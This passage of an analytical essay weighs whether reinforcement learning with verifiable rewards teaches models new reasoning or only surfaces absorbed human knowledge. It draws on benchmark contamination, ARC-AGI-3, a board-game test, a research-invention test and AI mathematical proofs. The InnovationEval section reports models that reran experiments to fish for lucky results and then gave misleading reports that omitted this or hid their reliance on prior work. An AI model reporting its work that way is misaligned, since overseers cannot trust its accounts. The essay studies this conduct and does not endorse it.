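His other argument was that RLVR cannot have completely transformed models whose written reasoning people can still follow. But a model can get much better at solving problems while its reasoning stays readable. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model wrote 96% of the tokens and the success rate still nearly doubled. The trained model's solutions were about twice as long as the base model's and contained the word "Wait" much more often, but their English was still easy to follow.

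Some of Byrnes's readers make the related objection that most of a model's computation happens between one token and the next and never appears in the text. Byrnes replies that he is ruling out only a total transformation, like that of a teenager who takes her first course in number theory and, many years later, understands the most advanced work in the field. Her later notes would make no sense to her younger self. By that standard, RLVR has so far changed models little. This seems right, but a much smaller change could still account for most of a year's progress.

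### Counting in bits

Byrnes also estimates the two contributions in *bits*, where one bit is a doubling of the probability of success. Suppose an untrained model, which produces random tokens, has about a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of completing a task. Imitative learning raises this to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it to 90%.

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10$$

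On these invented numbers, imitative learning supplies 322 bits and RLVR supplies 10. The last 10 bits are still what makes the model useful.

The result changes if the task has many steps. Suppose it has 20, all of which have to go right, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is $0.1^{20}$, or 1 in $10^{20}$. If RLVR raises success on each step to 95%, that chance rises to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. This is a gain of about 65 bits, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

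Byrnes doubts that ProRL found new kinds of solution because, in his view, raising the probability of a step from 10% to 95% doesn't create a path that was entirely absent before. The base model's successes could be so rare that finding one would take around $10^{20}$ attempts, more than any experiment could run. Pass@256 would then be zero before training and almost 100% afterwards, and the researchers would report that the base model never solved the task.

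He also replies that a longer task lowers an untrained model's chance of success. If the model has a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in $10^{2000}$. Imitative learning then supplies about 6,600 bits and RLVR 65. But the ratio depends heavily on how much text a step contains. If each step is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of getting all 20 right at random is 1 in $10^{100}$, and imitative learning supplies 266 bits, only four times as many as RLVR.

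The calculation is a sound account of where a model's total abilities come from, but it is a poor guide to what drives progress from one model to the next. Most of the bits from imitative learning probably go towards abilities that GPT-2 already had to some extent in 2019, such as forming words and sentences. If last year's model completes a task 0.1% of the time and this year's completes it 90% of the time, the improvement is about 10 bits, and RLVR could have supplied all of them.

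### When is an ability new?

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense RLVR can never produce a solution that the base model could not. One participant in the online discussion of Yue and colleagues' study gives the example of a neural network that has learned arithmetic but still has a tiny chance of answering "duck" to 2 + 2, which has nothing to do with what it learned. Similarly, a model might have a tiny chance of writing out a proof from the year 3000 without being able to derive it.

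So we need a threshold for calling an ability "new". The 20-step ability is new to someone who wants to use the model, because no amount of money would have been enough to get it from the base model. But it isn't new in the sense of an idea that wasn't in the training data, because the base model could already produce every step. Much of the disagreement over RLVR comes from mixing up these two senses of "new".

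Forecasts need to account for both new abilities and better use of existing ones. Greater reliability alone can lengthen time horizons a great deal, since halving the failure rate per step doubles the horizon. But the participant who gave the "duck" example also argues that this kind of progress has a limit. Once every step is almost certain to succeed, there is nothing left to gain from reliability, and the model still can't complete a task that includes a step it cannot do.

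The range of tasks a model can learn through RLVR may grow during training, however. RLVR can't start with the 20-step task, because the model would almost never earn a reward. It could start with two-step tasks, which the model completes 1% of the time. Once the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the 20-step task about 1% of the time and can begin to practise it. Each round of training builds on the last, so after many rounds the model may do things that the original almost never would have done. How far this can go without new human data is unknown.

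### Learning from one bit per attempt

Another reason to expect little from RLVR is that it gives a model very little information to learn from. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the amount in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token every time, which could convey up to 16 bits. Because most text is fairly predictable, Ord puts the usual figure at about 3 bits per token. In RLVR, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed, which is at most one bit.

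A long chain of reasoning in 2025 took over 10,000 tokens, so the model got less than 0.0001 bits per token from reinforcement learning, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On the longest software tasks, where Ord thinks an attempt might take a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million. He warns that these bit counts are upper limits on how much a model could learn, not measurements of how much it does learn. Developers can also give partial credit, and some bits are worth much more than others, with the exact wording of a hasty website comment worth very little.

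Even one bit per attempt is often too generous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Bits per sample* that a pass or fail teaches less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Learning whether an attempt passed | Seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
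| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

Patel thinks this explains why RLVR seems only to bring out existing abilities. When the base model almost never succeeds at a task, RLVR gives it almost nothing to learn from. Developers can partly avoid this by making tasks harder as the model improves, which keeps its success rate away from zero.

A small amount of information can still change a model a great deal. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per training step and eight attempts at each. A thousand steps would supply at most about a million bits, roughly the information in 20,000 words of plain text. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining supplied around 30 trillion bits. Twenty thousand words can't hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts, but they are enough for a long handbook on how to tackle problems. A rule such as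 "check the answer by a second method" takes only a few words and can help with thousands of tasks.

Beren Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but was puzzled by how well RLVR works. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that RLVR can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. He also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works worse in practice than RLVR, although by Ord's argument it should work far better because it provides information about every token.

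Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the few bits of information from RLVR all concern whether an attempt succeeded, not how it was worded. When a model instead imitates a 10,000-token solution, nearly all of the training goes into reproducing the exact wording, and very little into the few choices that made the solution work. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation well, since about 4% of the tokens accounted for most of the gain.

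On this account, RLVR still gets little information, so it can change a model's parameters only slightly, though Millidge adds that a slight change can greatly alter a large model's behavior. This is why developers first do *mid-training*, in which the model imitates examples similar to the tasks it will practice. Millidge says RLVR on language models does not yet have to explore much, because pretraining has already given the model a vast range of things to try. Where that range has gaps, developers fill them with better mid-training data. That counts in favor of the knowledge explanation, even though it comes from an account of why RLVR works so well.

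Ord and Millidge both expect the gains from RLVR to be narrow. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, whereas RLVR concentrates on the tasks that developers choose. Patel suggests how this might happen. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model uses a shortcut suited to one type of problem, and the shortcut works 80% of the time. A more general method works 90% of the time, but the model tries it in only one attempt in 1,000. The shortcut is then rewarded about 180 times as often, and training makes it even more common, although the general method is better and would also work on other types of problem.

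## How models perform on tasks unlike their training data

If RLVR mostly rewards shortcuts suited to one type of problem, as Patel suggests, models should improve quickly on the types they have practised and slowly on everything else. If it teaches them to solve new problems, they should improve on familiar and unfamiliar tasks together.

The earlier formula for the failure rate per step, $q = u \times f$, quantifies these predictions. If every step in a test is unfamiliar, the unfamiliar share $u$ is 1, so the result depends only on $f$, the failure rate on unfamiliar steps.

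| | Horizon on ordinary tasks | Horizon on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start ($u$ = 10%, $f$ = 10%) | 69 steps | 7 steps |
| After training on more human work ($u$ = 5%) | 138 steps | 7 steps |
| After getting better at unfamiliar steps ($f$ = 5%) | 138 steps | 14 steps |

The AI does much worse on unfamiliar tasks in all three rows, so a low score on those tasks doesn't favor either explanation. The explanations differ on whether that score rises as fast as its scores on other tests.

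No real test has a $u$ of exactly 1, since every task has something in common with other tasks. It is also hard to keep $u$ high, because developers can train on similar tasks once a test becomes well known.

### Test problems in the training data

The simplest way for a test to become familiar is *contamination*, where the training data includes the test's problems or answers. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 bugs from real open-source programs. The model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, then hidden tests check whether the fix works.

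OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the hidden tests reject correct fixes. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions.

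The other reason is that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some of the original fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line number.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair has also memorized the arbitrary function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled from the program's later release notes a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

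OpenAI's sample contains 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who repaired every fault well but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists an independent score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July. If that run covered all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed at most 15 and so passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It could have passed some by luck or by following common naming habits, but 67 is a lot, and memory is the most likely explanation for many of them.

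OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found much less contamination and no model could recite a complete repair. Kaliaperumal gives scores on both benchmarks for two models:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 64.6% |

Pro's problems are also harder, so these drops don't measure contamination. The Pro scores come from OpenAI's tables and the Verified scores from an outside tester, which makes them even harder to compare. A proper test would use old and new problems of equal difficulty. Still, models that could only repeat repairs they had memorized would do far worse than 65% or 80% on Pro. Contamination inflated the Verified scores, but it can't be the main source of models' skill at repairing code.

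### Puzzles with their own rules

A new problem can still be of a type the model has practiced often. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to make such practice useless. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one colored grid into another. The solver has to work out the rule from a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid.

Models without extended reasoning did badly on these puzzles for years, however much text they had trained on. They were still doing badly in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress. This looks like good evidence for the problem-solving explanation, since training on more human text had helped so little.

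The foundation is more doubtful about the scores that followed. It believes that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A private test puzzle would then be only a new example of a familiar type, like tomorrow's sudoku.

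One sign of this comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it grids of digits without naming the test or mentioning colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only when they have broad knowledge of a field and their answers can be checked exactly. It adds that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, because many people who reason very well about chess would struggle with tax law.

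### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another, and the games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one short program could solve two of them. If that program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

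The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, and thinking doesn't count as an action. People can solve every game. In March, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize has since published these results:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
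| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 has two scores because the result depends heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's standard scaffold deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. So some of the models' apparent inability to learn the games came from the scaffold discarding their earlier reasoning and messages.

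The best score on the standard scaffold rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, so the scaffold doesn't explain the whole jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, and the later scores in the table may also come from developers' scaffolds.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. By this measure, Astra is more sample-efficient than the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline, as the problem-solving explanation predicts.

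A model can also use fewer actions by trying out possibilities in its reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. But reasoning can't be the main reason for Astra's score, because Astra reached 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". That makes practice on similar games a more plausible explanation, since people can also do things without deliberation after enough practice.

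### Whether the models had practised similar games

Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and the company has not explained the model's gain on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the gain with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games.

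Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result might be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less. So the improvement was probably partly general and partly specific to this kind of game, in unknown proportions.

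In the table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, are almost equal on the harder grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores 72.4% on the games and Inkling scores 2.6%. If the grids measured a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, the two models' game scores should have been closer. Different scaffolds could explain some of this 28-fold gap, though memory settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Inkling might also be bad at keeping track of a long game, whatever its rules.

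If developers did train models on thousands of invented games, the models' skill is narrower than it appears from the scores. But it wouldn't be absorbed human knowledge in the usual sense, because a model can practise such games against an automatic check without anyone showing it how to play. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore hard to explain by human demonstrations, though it's still uncertain how widely the skill applies.

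### Learning an obscure board game

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness, because it wanted a game that would be new to models and did not depend on vision. The test covers the opening part, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the first results, from July. Models had the rulebook and could take notes, but their scores stayed flat over as many as 30 games. They kept mishandling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player choosing at random. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score.

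Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher. This is almost exactly what the knowledge explanation predicts, since it holds that newer models bring more knowledge to a task but learn no more than older ones while doing it. Epoch took the results as evidence that models were still limited by what they had trained on.

That finding held for about two months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models now score above the median human on average, starting with GPT-6 Astra, and occasionally match the best. Astra found how to exploit a card that earlier models had used without discovering its full power. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure more than the ability to find one trick.

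Epoch also separates what a model learns through practice from what it already knew. It takes the model's better score from two games played after eight practice games and subtracts its better score from two games played without practice. General knowledge of board games should help about equally in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects learning. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

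Some of this improvement may come from keeping better notes. Models can carry lessons from one game to the next only through notes and automatic summaries, and an outside auditor found that the notes in July were full of anecdotes and uncorrected contradictions. Developers train models on long software tasks that reward good notes, so the models could have learned the skill there, which would still be transfer from software to a board game. Training on similar games could also have helped, and an outsider would struggle to rule that out.

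Other games are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which OpenAI says came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players have written a lot about how to win the original.

### Which measures sped up

The tests so far show how well particular models do at unfamiliar tasks, but the two explanations differ mainly over how fast models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared rates of improvement on four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, which has models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the later ones.

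On the first three measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all models fitted best. So models improved on the strange tasks at a steady rate, while their progress on the more familiar ones sped up.

The knowledge explanation would predict this lag, but Epoch suggests another possible reason for it. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reasoning models may have improved mainly at trying things, reading the results and trying again, and the test's limits leave little room for that.

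Epoch adds that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up. By giving this separate reason, Epoch comes close to conceding that progress speeds up on the kinds of task models practise. WeirdML tasks involve programming and are scored automatically, so a general gain in programming ability should have shown up there to some degree.

The result is also statistically weak, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The study dates from April, before the jumps on ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers progress in general, so it can't show whether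 performance on unusual tasks has caught up.

### Seeing what is in a picture

A task can be unfamiliar to a model because it is too easy for anyone to have written about. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning. In one picture, a man in a black beanie breaks his group's pattern by looking right while everyone else looks ahead or slightly left.

On 387 of the tasks, the researchers compared models with and without an agent loop, which lets a model work in several steps. With the loop, cases of misidentified objects, people or roles fell from 181 to 147, and misjudged sizes, distances or fits fell from 137 to 105. But models mistook things that overlap in a picture for things lined up in space about as often with the loop (101 times) as without it (102).

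This visual weakness still partly fits the knowledge explanation. People seldom write down what they can see at a glance, so a model that learns mainly from text has little of this knowledge to absorb. Poor vision is a less convincing explanation for the early failures at the ARC-AGI-3 games and Earthborne Rangers. Models received the ARC-AGI-3 games as text, according to OpenAI, and in Earthborne Rangers, Epoch gave models that struggled with the map a text-based tool for finding routes.

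### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether models can invent something that people have invented but the models have never seen. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), each model had to develop a new method of training language models after pretraining, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. The model had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments, analyze the results and decide what to try next. It had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

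The baseline was SDPO, a method human researchers presented in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary RLVR doesn't use the error messages that often explain why an attempt failed. SDPO shows the model this feedback, computes the probability the model would then have given each token of its attempt, and trains the model towards those probabilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper, and neither came close to matching its result. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the apparent gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. With equal training time and without the lucky runs, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Owen and Bye think even that came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

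Both models described their results misleadingly. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that its repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report barely mentioned them, and Sol's report left out its own repeated runs. Both reports also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms were based on.

By the time Epoch finished, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched for that name in the code it was given. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and stopped after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original SDPO.

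Astra's result seems to support the knowledge explanation quite directly, since Astra did best and had read the paper containing the answer. But Astra was also a stronger model in general, so having read the paper may not account for its whole lead. If models can't match a method they have read about, part of their difficulty is in carrying out ideas rather than having them, so Sol and Fable 5 might have scored badly even with a good idea.

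The comparison with people is also harsher than it looks, because SDPO is one of the methods that worked well enough to publish, out of everything researchers tried that year. An expert given 3,000 chip-hours and told to invent something equally good would usually fail too, and Epoch did not report how experts would do under the same conditions. The test covers only one invention and very few models. It is good evidence that last summer's models couldn't reliably produce a strong new method on demand, but weaker evidence that they lacked an ability most researchers have.

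Models can also greatly speed up research without inventing methods. Owen and Bye note that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and optimize a defined metric. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the recent acceleration in capabilities. Engineering and optimization have many examples to learn from and clear checks, so it would fit the knowledge explanation if models had improved at them but not at invention. Owen and Bye think models have improved at invention too, and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

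## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show

The models that Epoch AI tested last summer could not reinvent an existing training method. In the same year, other AI systems settled mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades. These proofs are consistent with the view that AI progress comes from absorbing human knowledge only if people supplied all the important ideas and the models combined them. To tell whether that happened, we need to know how the proofs work and how much help the models had.

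### The Unique Games Conjecture

In one map-coloring problem, every border has a rule that fixes the color on one side given the color on the other. If some coloring obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by coloring one country, following the rules outward, and starting again with a different color if they clash. But if even the best coloring breaks 1% of the rules, this method soon departs from it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colors, it is then NP-hard to find a coloring that obeys even 1% of the rules. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that seem to have none.) The conjecture implies that for a large family of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

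On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a conjecture among 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody seems to have steered the model towards the conjecture. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that it came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different question about approximation.

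A proof like this needs an error-correcting code, which here means a redundant way of writing down a proposed coloring so that a few random checks will expose a bad one. Complexity theorists had tried several such codes. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote on the night of the release that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and that nobody could read it without AI help. She still suspected that a more natural code would do. (Aaronson, who is married to her, published her messages.)

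Xie had AI models read the manuscripts on 38 prominent problems, and the models also classed the central device of this proof as new. The device hides the colors in a much larger space and adds noise that rarely disturbs an honest answer. It is designed so that the proof can finish by applying an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra without changing it. The proof therefore combines a new construction with a large piece of human work.

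Dor Minzer, one of the three behind that theorem, had spent seven years on related questions. In 2026 he and two doctoral students at MIT proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. When they heard rumors of OpenAI's result in September, they rushed out a 95-page preprint, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also used a new error-correcting code. They knew the existing ideas as well as anyone, but combining those ideas had not been enough.

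### The unit distance problem

If $n$ points are placed on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one centimeter apart? A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. Since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², each point well inside the grid has 12 others at 5 times the grid spacing. Scaling the grid so that this distance is one centimeter gives about $6n$ pairs. Using √1105 times the spacing instead gives each point 32 such neighbors, for about $16n$ pairs. Larger grids allow still better choices, but the gain is slow. Written as a power of $n$, the number of pairs has an exponent that falls back towards 1 as $n$ grows. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does essentially better.

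In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found one. For infinitely many values of $n$, its arrangements have at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number that doesn't shrink. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) adds that the company came across the proof while evaluating the model. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

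The model built its arrangements with existing tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Model Yields Polynomial Gain on Unit Distance Pairs* names infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists have had since the 1960s. Applying these tools to a question about dots on paper was new.

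Byrnes mainly has this result in mind when he says that mathematicians can follow AI proofs with concepts they already have, and it fits his argument well. It also fits Greenblatt's view that models make up for modest reasoning with very broad knowledge. Few people who study arrangements of points also know class field towers, but models are trained on text about both. Someone who had read about both might have solved the problem years ago.

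### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Broad reading does much less to explain a proof from November. A quantum computer can sometimes answer a question about a long string of bits by reading exponentially fewer of them than an ordinary computer must. In the known examples, the string has a special structure, such as a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such speed-ups always need structure, so that on most inputs an ordinary computer can approximate the quantum computer's behavior with only polynomially more reads.

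They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. A quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial $p$ in the input bits, and its degree $d$ is at most twice the number of reads. The *influence* of a bit is the average squared change in $p$ when that bit flips:

$$\text{Inf}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X)-p(X^{i}))^2\big]$$

The theorem shows that if $p$ has variance at least $\varepsilon$, some bit has influence at least $(\varepsilon/d)^7$. An ordinary computer can therefore read an influential bit, fix its value and repeat, finding another such bit each time until little uncertainty is left. For polynomials in general, earlier guarantees shrank exponentially as $d$ grew, which made them useless for this purpose.

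In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence describes choosing the problem and building the software in which many copies of a non-public Anthropic model worked on it. The copies searched the literature, proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. On the third day they had a complete proof with an exponent of 22. When asked to continue, they lowered the exponent to 11 and then 7. The proof assistant Lean checked each version.

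Before proposing any of the paper's main statements, the copies had found an inequality by David Reimer in the literature and set the goal of adapting it to *fractional certificates*, which measure how much of the input one must know to determine the answer. Both ideas were familiar to specialists. Aaronson and Ambainis had pointed out that their conjecture implies a quantum counterpart of a theorem that Clifford Smyth proved using Reimer's inequality. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had already applied fractional certificates to this kind of function and conjectured an inequality about them. Turturean's paper shows that their inequality is false as stated, so the model could not simply have proved the missing step as they had written it.

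The people working on this conjecture therefore had the main ingredients for years, and even a pointer from one to another, but they lacked the argument that connects them. Finding that argument is hard to explain by a model's wider reading, and this is the clearest of the three cases for the problem-solving explanation.

People sometimes guide the work much more closely. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) addresses a conjecture about which yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits survives best when noise corrupts the string. A team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong supplied the function that reduced the whole problem to an optimization in 14 variables, and AI then led the effort to solve it. The paper credits AI with "the overwhelming majority of the novel ideas". But counting ideas is a poor way to divide the credit, because one idea that turns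 an intractable problem into a finite calculation can matter more than dozens that carry out the calculation.

### One problem in eleven

Famous successes give a misleading picture if nobody counts the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The 722 manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. That rate is very high for problems that people had left open, though some of the 372 are partial results and the rate depends on how OpenAI chose its list. A single prompt can also start a very large computation, so the model did not necessarily find its proofs quickly.

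A model that fails on 91% of problems might have a 9% chance of solving each one, or it might reliably solve 9% of them and never solve the rest. In the first case, 25 independent attempts at each problem would solve about 91% of them. In the second, the extra attempts would add nothing. The truth is presumably in between, and repeating the attempts on the failed problems would show which case is closer.

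The problems beyond AI's reach have also been changing fast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI published ten earlier results on August 1, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems. By early September OpenAI had solved one, about the behavior of fluids. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The published mathematics available to OpenAI's models can hardly have changed between August and September, so more computing power, more attempts and a better model are all likelier explanations for OpenAI's success than newly absorbed human knowledge.

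### Would the same standard make Andrew Wiles a recombiner?

The best reply from those who think AI progress comes from absorbing human knowledge is that all these results recombine human concepts. Byrnes compares what an expert learns from such a proof to a stranger's name, a new fact but not a new way of thinking.

Much of the October release fits this description. Xie found that the results often applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. For example, mathematicians had asked since 1979 whether an infinite group called Thompson's group F is amenable, which roughly means that one can take fair averages over it. OpenAI's model settled the question in five pages, using a theorem that Benyamini and Sternfeld had published in 1983 about maps that move every point of an infinite-dimensional ball. In Xie's tables, nine of the 38 entries have the plain label "combination" and one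 has "incremental". The other 28 list at least one device as new or close to new. These are provisional judgments by AI readers, which may have missed some precedents.

The claim that experts can easily follow the proofs is less well supported. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper unaided. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about twelve working years.

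But a proof can be long and badly written without containing unfamiliar ideas. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of arrows of length at most 1, we can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant. The first proof, by an AI research agent, was highly technical. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) explains that much of the complicated mathematics in the first proof was unnecessary, and that Karingula and Lovett then found a proof without it. The Riemann hypothesis proof may also become shorter once people have worked on it.

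The proofs could have been hard to find even if experts could follow every one in an afternoon, because the right combination of known ideas may be one among trillions.

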